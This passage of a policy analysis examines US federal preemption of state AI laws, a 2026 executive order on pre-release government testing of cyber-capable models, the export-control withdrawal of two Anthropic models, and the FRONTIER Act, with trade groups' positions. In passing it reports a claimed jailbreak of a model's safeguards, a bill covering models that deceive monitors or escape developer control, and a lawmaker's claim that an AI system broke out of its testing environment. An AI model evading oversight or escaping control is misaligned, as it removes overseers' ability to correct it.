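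Six months earlier, while the moratorium was before Congress, Wagener had put the total at up to $269 billion in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025). That article assumed larger contract savings, $65 billion, but only $204 billion in tax revenue, because it added the same $120 billion to GDP every year instead of letting the gain grow. The later total was more than twice as large, without any new estimate of how state laws affect adoption. The earlier article also urged Congress to count the savings when scoring the proposal's effect on the budget, which would have been useful for a provision that had to satisfy the Byrd Rule.

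Preemption may still save money, since conflicting rules can slow the adoption of a useful tool, and a national market is worth having. But the $600 billion figure is essentially a forecast of AI's total benefits, attributed to preemption, and Congress should not use it to decide whether to override a state's safety law.

### Preemption without a federal rule

*Ten Years of Total Immunity*, a paper on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, gave the opponents' simplest reply, that the moratorium would replace state laws "with nothing". The Chamber answered that a pause would give Congress time to adopt tailored national rules "as necessary". But the Chamber proposed no deadline, and the moratorium would have lasted ten years whether or not Congress acted. Congress has still not enacted a frontier safety law. If the moratorium had become law and every state had complied, California could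 not have enforced Senate Bill 53 until 2035.

The two sides also disagreed about how much the moratorium would block. According to the opponents' paper, the wording was broad enough to block lawsuits over fraud, discrimination and wrongful death whenever an AI system was involved. The Chamber described the moratorium as applying only to "AI-specific" rules, which would leave ordinary lawsuits available. Even on the Chamber's reading, a court would usually become involved only after someone had been hurt. The threat of a lawsuit may encourage a careful company to test its model, but it does not give the government or the public access to the results.

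A moratorium would also have weakened Congress's bargaining position. Companies that dislike differing state laws have a reason to accept federal duties in exchange for a single set of rules, but much of that reason would disappear if they got uniform rules without the duties. Some supporters of preemption came to accept that an exchange was necessary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026) described a consensus after the moratorium's defeat that Congress should not preempt state laws without a national framework. The paper called this consensus "deviously simple" because it left the framework's contents open. The White House could therefore offer a framework in March 2026 that gave frontier developers no safety duties, and most of the associations welcomed it.

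The best argument for national rules on frontier models came from Albright, who argued that state laws on them deal with matters such as weapons of mass destruction, which the federal government is often better placed to handle. A model that can help someone make a weapon is as dangerous in Ohio as in California. But this argument supports putting a federal duty in place before removing the state ones. The House bills of 2026 would pair preemption with such duties, and the latest revision of the FRONTIER Act would also leave stricter state laws in force.

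## The June 2026 executive order and the forced withdrawal of two models

On June 2, 2026, less than three months after the White House published its framework for preemption, President Trump signed an order inviting developers to let the government examine models with advanced hacking abilities before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, which withdrew two models from all its customers. Five of the six associations responded publicly to the order. Public searches found no response from any of them to the withdrawal.

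### Why the administration wanted to see models early

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit flaws in software. The company gave it to selected organizations through Project Glasswing so they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces the June order to that announcement.

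Attackers could use such a model as readily as defenders, so it mattered who got it first, and in April Anthropic was making that choice largely by itself. An OpenAI executive told Politico that no single lab should make such decisions, according to Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*. Early access would also help the government protect its own networks.

The administration was uneasy about calling any of this regulation. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes "a brief flirtation" with licensing the most powerful models. But the law firm King & Spalding noted that the White House denied in a social media post that it was overseeing AI models at all, saying such overreach would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

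### The draft that Trump shelved in May

Trump planned to sign an order in late May but called off the ceremony hours beforehand. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it", according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The venture capitalist David Sacks, who had advised Trump on AI, reportedly told him that voluntary vetting would act as a de facto licensing regime and slow releases (Politico, cited in Fortune, 2026). Sacks also reportedly said that a later administration could easily make the vetting mandatory.

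Accounts conflict on whether testing under the draft was voluntary. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* refers to "90-day mandatory testing". But Shapero and Nazzaro (2026) of The Hill, which had obtained a copy, wrote that companies would have volunteered their models for up to 90 days of testing before public release, and that the draft stressed that testing was not mandatory. The Washington Times (2026) also described an invitation to companies. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, called the signed order "nearly identical" to a draft that Politico had published on May 22, which suggests that the two did not differ on whether testing was mandatory.

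The Hill's account is the best sourced, and the draft order was almost certainly voluntary. The main known change in the signed order cut the government's access from 90 days to 30. Sacks's objection therefore applied to the signed order almost as much as to the draft.

### What the order asked of developers

The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, defines a "covered frontier model" by its ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the threshold using classified tests, after consulting other officials. The definition does not include compute or biological weapons capability, so a model that could teach an amateur to grow a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered, although CAISI tests for biological risks under its own voluntary agreements.

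The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer would be able to:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners, who would use the model early to protect critical infrastructure

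The order places the 30 days before release to trusted partners, not before public release as many news reports said. It does not say how long those partners should have exclusive access. Suppose the developer of the imaginary model from the first section asks for a decision on day 5 and gets one on day 15. Officials test the model until day 45, leaving trusted partners 15 days before the planned public release on day 60. If the partners need a month, the public release moves to day 75. The order also sets no deadline for telling a developer whether its model is covered, so the delay could begin earlier.

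The partners' stage matters because the government's 30 days may be too short for repairs. If the model found 2,000 serious flaws in widely used software and the software's makers could fix 40 a day, they would need 50 days, well within the 90 days in the draft. After 30 days, 800 flaws would remain, and the makers would have to fix them while only trusted partners had the model.

Just Security warned that the arrangement could limit a model to a small group indefinitely, since the order did not define a trusted partner or say when everyone else would get access. Under the order's terms, though, that could happen only if the developer agreed. The law firm WilmerHale pointed out in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that developers kept control over when to release, and that the order gave the government no veto.

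The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer stops officials from citing that section as authority for a license, but not from using powers they already have under other laws. Another clause says the order does not impair any department's legal authority, and a third says that nobody can enforce the order in court. A developer could therefore cite the disclaimer in an argument with officials but could not sue over a breach of it.

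### What the associations said about the order

The day before the signing, BSA published *Giving Cyber Defenders First Access to Frontier AI Security Models*, which asked for a voluntary process to give trusted defenders early access to models much better than others at finding and exploiting flaws. BSA wanted defined roles, criteria and procedures, and warned that "informal, case-by-case processes will not scale". It also wanted participants to understand how officials made decisions.

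The next day BSA (2026) welcomed the order's "voluntary and phased approach" and praised it for starting a "structured and transparent process". The order did provide a structure, but the praise for transparency was premature, since the tests were classified and the order contained no criteria for choosing partners. Some of BSA's members had a commercial reason to be pleased, because a company that sells security software would gain a good deal from seeing a powerful model weeks before its customers and competitors. Just Security argued more generally that leading firms might welcome such an arrangement because it would let them help decide who gets privileged access.

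CCIA (2026) also supported the order, particularly praising its "commitment to a voluntary framework" and its safeguards for confidentiality and intellectual property. The order only requires "appropriate" safeguards, which officials had yet to write when CCIA praised them. TechNet applauded a "collaborative, innovation-driven approach" to cybersecurity. Its chief executive, Linda Moore, mentioned the secure deployment of advanced models but did not comment on the 30 days or on whether review should stay voluntary.

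ITI responded in Senate testimony on June 11, a week after a draft of the Great American AI Act appeared in the House. Flynn called the order a "constructive, pro-innovation step" and asked Congress to build on it by writing CAISI into law and increasing its funding. The order gives the Commerce Department a consulting role through the director of NIST and puts the NSA in charge of deciding which models are covered, but it does not mention CAISI. ITI presented its request as a continuation of the order, but a better-funded CAISI would also give developers a civilian agency to deal with. In its statement, BSA did not object to the NSA's role, although it had called CAISI the right home for such testing a month earlier.

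ITI also asked Congress for a long-term renewal of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which was due to lapse on September 30. The act protects companies from some legal liability when they share information about threats and software flaws. The order created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, through which companies and officials would find flaws and coordinate repairs. Companies would be less willing to report flaws to it if doing so could expose them to lawsuits.

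NetChoice was the only association to criticize the order. Its policy director, Patrick Hedger, expected a "light-touch and collaborative approach" while Trump was in office but feared how later presidents would use the order's vague powers. He cited earlier administrations' pressure on social media companies and predicted that the framework would "not remain voluntary" without more safeguards or a national law from Congress. The Association for Competitive Technology said it hoped the framework would stay voluntary. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) warned of "a de facto gatekeeping regime" in ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026).

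Searches found no statement on the order from the US Chamber of Commerce. Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives from many industries, welcomed the order. Its support does not establish the Chamber's position, even though the two groups' members overlap.

### The withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On June 12 the Commerce Department barred non-US nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 without the department's approval. The ban covered foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders working for international partners, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic suspended both models for everyone a day later, presumably because it had no quick way to check the citizenship of all its users.

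Anthropic said the government believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company replied that the risks were no different from those of models already on sale, and that a "narrow potential jailbreak" should not cause the recall of a model that hundreds of millions of people could use. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had prompted the action by raising concerns with the White House. Without the technical evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether the danger justified the response.

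Export controls are an awkward tool for this purpose. They cover exports and technology that a company shares with a foreign national inside the United States, but a customer who queries Fable 5 receives only answers, never the model's weights. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the directive an unprecedented use of export law because it targeted the mere use of a model. The legal publication Lawfare found that the government had never enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The Biden administration had briefly put model weights on the control list, but Trump rescinded that rule.

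Commerce partly lifted its restrictions on June 26, when Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees could use Mythos 5 without a license, according to Tech Policy Press. Fable 5 stayed blocked, and the administration did not explain why. Commerce lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, and Anthropic restored the models on July 1, after customers had been without Fable 5 for about 18 days.

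OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. At the government's request, it instead gave the model to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. No public order compelled OpenAI to delay the broader release. Altman called the change "bad news" and said OpenAI was working with the government to make the model generally available as fast as it could. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

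Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration. It had refused to loosen contract terms that barred the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labeled it a supply-chain risk. Just Security noted speculation that this dispute was why Commerce had singled out Anthropic. The evidence for that motive is circumstantial, and the request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that officials were worried about more than one company's models.

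### The associations' silence

The six associations may have objected privately or made a statement that searches did not find. The clearest public complaint from a trade group came from the Software & Information Industry Association, which is not one of the six. Its head of public policy, Paul Lekas, wanted a formal process to replace "an ad hoc process and a one-off license process", according to a Politico report summarized in PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

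The same report offers one explanation for the silence. Industry representatives said they were wary of pressing the White House for answers in case it imposed export controls on them too. An adviser to frontier labs described companies as "walking on eggshells". Some people would criticize the action only anonymously. One industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) said foreign customers would hesitate to buy American AI if they thought Washington could disable it.

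Fear cannot be the whole explanation, because tech groups had defended Anthropic in March. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Urge Trump to Drop Anthropic Supply-Chain Risk Label* (2026) reported that groups representing companies such as Google and Apple publicly asked Trump to reconsider the Pentagon's label. The June action was shorter and may have ended before an association could agree on a statement. The report about Jassy also suggests a division within the industry. If one large technology company had urged the government to act against another's model, an association would have struggled to write a statement for both.

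ITI's position was especially awkward because Anthropic was still a member. The day before the directive, Flynn had told senators that a proposed law requiring companies to track exported chips would "create the impression of deepening U.S. government control" over American AI, and had mentioned European fears of an American "kill switch". Cutting off foreigners' access to two models gave Europeans a far better reason for that fear than a chip-tracking rule would have.

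Flynn had also asked Congress to leave the terms of export controls to BIS rather than set them in statute for years at a time. ITI also wanted clear rules, consultation with industry and a $215 million increase in BIS's budget. There is a good argument for flexibility when chips change every year, but the events of June showed the drawback of leaving so much to officials' discretion. A statute could have required Commerce to publish its reasons, limited how long an emergency restriction lasted and given Anthropic a quick appeal.

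### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The voluntary framework was due on August 1. On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the administration had finished it but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and submitted edits in late July, Fortune (2026) reported, citing Politico. The White House official said the administration was also working with "many more" companies. Five Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, wrote to ask for details of what they called an "unpredictable approach".

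The administration still had not published the framework by mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models the framework covered, who had access to the text and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. There is no sign that the administration has published it since.

Some secrecy is justified, because if the NSA published its tests, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and attackers might learn which techniques worried the agency most. These risks don't justify hiding how long officials have to reach a decision, how they choose trusted partners or what happens when a developer refuses to take part. Small developers deciding whether to join, and their customers, need this information.

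In a September paper, BSA repeated its call for a structured, transparent and predictable partnership and asked for a way to remove models from the partnership's scope promptly once equivalent or "near-equivalent" ones were available. That is sensible, since restricting a model when others like it are available would delay its maker without denying attackers much. But near-equivalent models could still differ in ways that matter, and someone would have to decide how similar they must be to qualify.

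### Did the review stay voluntary?

NetChoice correctly warned that the government might soon force developers to hold back models. Hedger trusted Trump not to do this and feared that his successors would, but the Trump administration did it ten days after the order. The R Street Institute, which favors free markets, called the action against Anthropic "the mandatory preclearance regime that order disclaimed". The left-leaning Center for American Progress similarly described the framework as "voluntary" in name only.

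The order's own review had not formally become compulsory. The framework did not exist in June, and Commerce relied on export law that predated the order. No public evidence shows that Anthropic was punished for refusing a test. It had a 2024 testing agreement with CAISI, but cooperating with one part of the government did not protect it from another. The Center for American Progress goes beyond the evidence in saying that the administration was punishing companies for not complying with its requests.

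OpenAI's delay is better evidence for the warning. The company received a request it could legally refuse, two weeks after a competitor had lost access to its entire market for two models. It may have agreed partly because it thought a gradual release was safer, and it already ran its own trusted-access program. But it had planned an open launch, and Altman plainly regretted the change. Any executive in that position would have asked what Commerce might do if the company refused. A request backed by that possibility works much like an order, except that a company cannot easily challenge it in court.

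Voluntary review could also become compulsory in practice for most large developers without any amendment to the order. WilmerHale expected the order's terms to spread into government purchasing rules and contracts. If the Pentagon bought only models that had completed the NSA's review, a developer that refused the review would lose the Pentagon as a customer, and its other customers might then demand the same assurance.

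NetChoice proposed more safeguards or a national law as remedies. The safeguards would do little unless Congress enacted them, because an executive order cannot take away powers that a statute grants, and the next president can quickly revoke it. The bills to codify CAISI would not have helped Anthropic either.

The associations usually object that a statutory power to block models would delay releases and give officials too much control, but in June officials delayed releases without such a power. Because Congress had never said when the government could restrict a dangerous model, Commerce chose the grounds, scope and duration itself. The Center for American Progress, despite its criticism, accepted that the government may sometimes need to act against a model, and proposed a temporary power with mandatory disclosure and judicial review. A developer might reasonably prefer that to a letter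 from the commerce secretary, even though it would write into law a power the associations had spent three years opposing.

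## The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

On June 4, 2026, two days after President Trump signed the order on early access to models, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted state laws on the development of AI models, which all six associations wanted. In return, the largest developers would have had to publish safety plans, report incidents and pay for outside audits. In July the two representatives introduced a revised version of these provisions as the FRONTIER Act, which would have preempted fewer state laws and let the commerce secretary suspend a model. In November Trahan proposed leaving stricter state laws in force.

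### The June draft

Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill preempting state AI laws, according to LawAI. Trahan finally agreed, and wrote that the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview had motivated her. Two more members of each party backed the draft, which the sponsors released for comment (Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

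The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a 269-page draft that covers frontier models, the workforce, research and cybersecurity. The frontier model rules, in its first title, apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and took in more than $50 million the year before. Later fine-tuning counts toward the operations total, a question BIS had left open in its 2024 reporting rule.

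Each of these companies would have to publish a report on every new model by the time it is released, and tell CAISI about a critical safety incident within 15 days. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue would also have to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risks. They would have to hire an IVO, an auditor licensed by CAISI, to check twice a year whether they were obeying the law and whether their safety practices were good enough. State attorneys general could sign up to receive the IVO's reports, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office.

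States would have lost the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models, and DLA Piper notes that "development" meant anything a developer did before deployment. That would probably have displaced the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's office told the Washington Examiner that it would also have displaced a California law requiring companies to summarize their training data (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026). The preemption, the frameworks and the audits would have expired after three years.

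### What changed by July

The sponsors introduced the *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (FRONTIER Act), H.R. 9925, on July 23 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It differs from the June draft in almost every provision that matters to developers.

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest tier | Model above 10^26 operations and over $50 million in annual revenue | Model above 10^26 operations, whatever the revenue |
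| Safety framework | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | "Large" developers: over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in 36 months |
| Outside review | Licensed IVO twice a year for the same developers | Yearly compliance audit for large developers; licensed IVO at least twice a year for "very large" ones, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in 36 months |
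| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Suspending a model | No power | Emergency orders from the commerce secretary |
| Regulator | CAISI | A new under secretary of commerce for AI security |
| State rules displaced | Laws aimed at AI development | Developers' duties on disclosure, audits and incidents involving catastrophic risk |
| Duration | Three years | No end date |

Adding a spending test changed which companies the stricter rules would cover. A startup that earns $20 million a year for three years and spends $2 billion of its investors' money on AI would have been exempt under the June draft. Under the July bill, it would be a large developer, required to write a framework and undergo an annual audit. A software company that earns $600 million a year, has spent $300 million on AI and has trained a frontier model would have needed two IVO reviews a year under the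 June draft. Under the July bill, it would have to file only the model reports and incident reports.

Both versions define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will cause death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must happen in one of a few ways, such as the model helping someone build a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack on its own or escaping its developer's control. In July the sponsors added a requirement that the harm come from a single incident, and excluded information people can already get elsewhere.

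The July bill also narrows the incidents that developers must report. The June definition included any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures", which could have covered every time a user tricked a chatbot into answering a forbidden question. The July bill drops that phrase but adds models that deceive their developers to get around monitoring. Developers would probably have far fewer incidents to report, though they would have much less time to report them. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office.

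Replacing CAISI as the regulator was probably wise. Developers may share more with CAISI because it cannot punish them, and under the June draft it would have both received voluntary disclosures and overseen mandatory audits. The July bill leaves CAISI out, so the center could continue as it is, but it would not gain the basis in law that four of the associations have sought.

### One developer's duties

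Suppose the developer of the imaginary model from the first section took in $3 billion last year and $7 billion over the past 36 months, spent $12 billion on AI in those 36 months, and used 4 × 10^26 operations to train the model. Under the July bill, it is a very large developer, so it has the duties of all three tiers. Suppose also that the bill became law on January 1, 2027.

Before releasing a new model, a developer would have to publish a report on the model's intended uses, any restrictions, the results of its tests for catastrophic risk and the extent to which outsiders took part in those tests. The developer could publish the report immediately before release. Neither version of the bill would require a developer to let government officials test a model.

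The under secretary would have to open a confidential channel for incident reports by the end of June. The developer would then have to report any theft of the model's weights within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened, and tell law enforcement within 24 hours about any incident that threatened imminent death or serious injury. Every three months, or on another schedule agreed with the under secretary, the developer would also have to summarize the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models.

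By January 1, 2028, the developer would have to register with the Commerce Department, name its main owners and pay a fee. It could not lawfully build or run a frontier model without a current registration. This requirement resembles model licensing, but the bill does not let officials reject a filing because they think a model is dangerous.

The developer's framework would be due the same day. In it, the developer would set its own risk thresholds, within minimum requirements from the under secretary. A developer might promise, for example, not to release any model able to break into a hospital's network unaided until the safeguards pass a certain test. The bill requires developers to follow their frameworks, so breaking that promise would violate federal law. But unless the minimum requirements ruled out the change, the developer could legally rewrite the promise the day before release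 and publish its reasons up to 30 days later.

An outside auditor would check every year whether the developer had followed the framework. The auditor would not need a license, but it could not have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee could not depend on its findings. The developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

The IVO would have the harder job of judging whether the framework and the developer's practices are good enough. The developer would have a year to hire an IVO after the under secretary licensed the first one able to take on a client. If the under secretary issued that license on October 1, 2027, the IVO's first six-monthly report might not arrive until about April 2029, more than two years after the bill became law.

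The bill requires the developer to reduce risk until a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. If a model is expected to bring $40 billion in benefits and has a 5 percent chance of causing a $300 billion disaster, the expected loss is $15 billion, so on a literal reading the model passes. The bill has no rule for weighing deaths against revenue, or for deciding whether benefits to customers can make up for harm to people who never used the model. An IVO could apply a stricter standard, and the under secretary could require one, but a developer would have grounds to object.

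Suppose the developer plans to release its new model on day 60, and on day 40 the IVO concludes that the model's hacking skills have invalidated its last favorable report. The IVO would have seven days to report this to the developer and the under secretary, the developer seven more to say what it planned to do, and the IVO another seven to judge the plan. If everyone took the full time, the IVO's opinion would arrive on day 61, a day after the release, but officials would have known about the problem since day 47. That is a clear improvement on the 2024 reporting rule, under which they could have learned of such a problem 45 days after release.

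Each violation would carry a fine of up to $1 million a day. A developer with $3 billion in annual revenue takes in about $8.2 million a day, so it could treat a single fine as a business expense. The Justice Department, or a state attorney general who had opted in, could also ask a court to order compliance, which might worry the developer more.

### Orders to suspend a model

An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then order the developer to stop training the model, releasing it or using it internally. The secretary could also act without an IVO's warning and against a developer in any tier.

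If the secretary served a provisional order on day 50, the developer would have until day 60 to ask for a hearing. The secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold the hearing and rule, and would have to show that the evidence supported the order. The order would lapse by day 95 unless the secretary issued a final one. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed on new findings. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

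The secretary's power to suspend a model is broader than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and any risk that exists today is present. Under a literal reading, the secretary could suspend a model because it might cause a disaster years from now. A court would probably expect more urgency, but Congress could remove the doubt by requiring that the harm, not just the risk, be imminent.

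In exchange, the bill would bar federal officials, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except through these orders. LawAI had called for legislation because officials were using powers of doubtful legality that were not designed for AI, with no due process for the company. The clause would have made it harder for Commerce to use export controls against Anthropic as it did in June. Officials could try to avoid the clause by citing a lesser danger to national security.

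Anthropic might not have been able to restore access to its models any sooner under the July bill's emergency power. Customers lost Fable 5 for about 18 days, while a provisional order could last 45, and courts could hear only constitutional claims against it until the secretary issued a final order. But the company would have received a written explanation and a hearing. Those protections matter a good deal to an industry worried about arbitrary action, yet TechNet did not mention the emergency power in its response to the bill.

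### What the associations said

NetChoice gave the most specific response to the June draft. Hedger called it "a great start" and praised the federal standard, a study of government censorship, and penalties for people who misuse AI instead of "unfair liability" for developers. He wanted changes to the "aggressive auditing regime" and to data-sharing requirements, which he said could put "entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records" at risk. NetChoice had rejected Biden's order outright but was willing to negotiate over a bill with far heavier duties, most likely because the draft also preempted state laws.

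BSA's Craig Albright called the draft "a credible and substantive effort". BSA (2026) praised it for strengthening CAISI, supporting research and the workforce, coordinating internationally and restoring protections for companies that share information about cyberattacks. Albright said only that BSA looked forward to giving its views on model definitions, thresholds, audits and reporting, which cover most of what the draft would have required of frontier developers.

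TechNet said in June that the draft should advance a "long-overdue conversation" about national rules. In July it called the draft "a constructive starting point" and welcomed the "continued evolution of the conversation" represented by the new bill. It said the country needed a federal framework for "evaluating national security risks", but neither statement mentioned audits, and TechNet should not be counted as a supporter of the bill.

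The US Chamber of Commerce had a good opportunity to comment on June 30, when it testified before a subcommittee of House Energy and Commerce, where both sponsors sit. In *Marty Durbin Written Testimony*, Durbin (2026) asked for a national AI framework and named several bills that the Chamber liked, but he did not name the Great American AI Act or mention audits of developers. He said that rules should focus on a system's intended use, that policymakers should use existing laws first, and that voluntary standards can often work better than "rigid mandates".

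Those principles fit the June draft badly because frontier developers don't intend their models to be used to make weapons. But Durbin also accepted "targeted safeguards" for new harms that current law does not address. Based on its testimony, the Chamber could use that exception to support duties on frontier developers without changing its principles, or it could argue that voluntary testing already deals with the problem.

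The positions of CCIA and ITI are harder to determine. On July 28, Lori Trahan's office published *What They're Saying*, a list of praise for the July bill from nine organizations, mostly research and advocacy groups. One of them, Fathom, called for a competitive market of independent verifiers. CCIA was not on the list, as Broadband Breakfast pointed out, and neither were the other five associations. Absence from a sponsor's list of supporters isn't evidence of opposition. The June draft would have met ITI's requests to write CAISI into law, increase its funding and renew the 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats, but that does not show what ITI thought of the audits.

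The July bill kept the duties on frontier developers but left out most of what BSA had praised in June, including the research and workforce programs. The sponsors had good reason to split the package, since a shorter bill is easier to pass. But an association whose members disagreed about audits could no longer point to other provisions that benefited all of them.

### What BSA asked for in July

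In its July 10 letter to the leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee, sent between the two versions, BSA wrote that any duties on frontier models should target "expert-level assistance" in creating chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, or advanced cyberattacks. It said the law should combine a high compute threshold with an evaluation of capabilities. It also called for narrow incident-reporting rules that send reports to a single national entity, allow enough time after discovery and do not duplicate other reporting requirements, such as those on cybersecurity.

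The July bill meets some of these requests. Its threshold of 10^26 operations is the one the Biden administration used in 2023, so more companies will have passed it by now. But the spending tests limit the costliest duties to a few of them. The under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. That suits BSA, though it will become a problem if better methods let companies train dangerous models with less computing power. The bill contains no evaluation of capabilities, so a model above the threshold would be covered even if it turned out to be harmless.

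The two differ more on which dangers they cover. BSA's wording describes a model that helps someone do harm. The bill also covers models that commit crimes without human oversight, escape their developers' control or deceive the people monitoring them. An escape like the one Houchin described might fall outside BSA's scope, since a model acting on its own is not assisting anyone. BSA gave the theft or unauthorized modification of weights only as an example of what developers might report, so it may be open to a longer list. But a law limited to models that help people do harm would miss some incidents that developers are best placed to notice.

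BSA did not say how much reporting time would be "sufficient", and 72 hours is short when engineers are still working out what happened. The bill makes the deadline more reasonable by starting the 72 hours only when the developer has enough facts to believe an incident has occurred, and by letting the developer amend the report later. A developer would file only once at the federal level, as BSA wanted, though state attorneys general could sign up for copies.

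The quarterly summaries of internal risks are the kind of routine reporting that BSA opposes. They are also one of the few ways officials could learn about a dangerous model that a developer uses but has not released.

The letter's request for preemption covers both the development and use of AI. Use probably matters more to most of BSA's members, which sell business software and will never spend $1 billion on training. The July bill would leave states free to regulate hiring tools and other uses, so those members would gain little from its preemption and would be affected mainly through its rules for their suppliers.

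### Whether audits would expose trade secrets

NetChoice's objection to the audits deserves serious examination because auditors would see a lot of sensitive information. Under the July bill, both the compliance auditor and the IVO could ask for unredacted records, staff interviews and access to systems. Their notes might describe how the developer trains its models, which both competitors and spies would value. The notes might also describe how the developer guards the weights and which attacks still work, which spies would want too.

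The word "entrepreneurs" is misleading. NetChoice was responding to the June draft, which would have required audits only for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In July the IVO reviews were narrowed to companies that had spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years. The yearly compliance audit could apply to a well-funded startup, but not to a small one with little funding.

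The protections against leaks by auditors are good. A developer could make a compliance auditor read documents on the developer's premises and forbid copies or notes. It could also impose security rules on an IVO, but these would have to be "narrowly tailored". The IVO would have to report any rules that limited its work. An IVO's subcontractors would have the same duty of confidentiality. The bill would also shield IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, but this immunity would not cover an IVO that leaked a developer's secrets.

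Published reports carry little risk either, because the developer could redact trade secrets, security details and its methods of preventing harm, as long as it described what it had removed and why. Officials who thought it had removed too much could ask the under secretary to review the redactions. Excessive redaction seems the greater danger, since customers would learn very little from a report without any details about safeguards.

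The protection is less consistent once the government has the documents. The bill exempts the IVO's reports and supporting materials from the Freedom of Information Act, but not incident reports, the quarterly summaries or the unredacted copies that developers must send to the under secretary. FOIA's general protection for confidential business information would probably cover most of these, and the bill directs officials to restrict access to the incident reports and summaries. Still, there is no obvious reason to exempt some documents expressly and leave the others to a general rule.

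The June draft went further by exempting information that companies gave to CAISI from FOIA and barring every level of government from using it to regulate them. The sponsors needed to clarify whether this clause covered audit reports or only voluntary disclosures. Protecting voluntary disclosures was a sensible way to keep companies talking to CAISI, but protecting audit reports too would have made the audits nearly pointless, since CAISI was supposed to refer violations to the attorney general.

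The protections for sensitive material are weakest at the state level. Any state attorney general could opt in to receive incident reports, risk summaries and IVO reports, and each one that did would be another office holding sensitive material about every leading developer. The federal FOIA exemption does not cover requests under state public-records laws. The bill lets the under secretary write rules for sending the documents securely but sets no requirements for how states store them. It is also unclear whether states would get the full IVO reports. One provision gives states redacted copies, while another lets them opt in to the reports that IVOs send to the under secretary.

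NetChoice therefore had a valid concern about data sharing. Congress could address it without weakening the audits by extending the FOIA exemption to all the documents, sending states only redacted reports unless they are investigating a violation, and requiring states to keep those reports confidential. An association that still objected after those changes would presumably be more concerned about what the auditors might conclude than about data sharing.

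### From a ceiling to a floor

Preemption caused more trouble for the June draft than the audits did. The Washington Examiner reported that Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called it a "non-starter". Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the bill "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Two union presidents gave it a "hard no". The law firm ArentFox Schiff reported in *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* that many observers expected the draft to fail because of opposition from some in industry and Congress.

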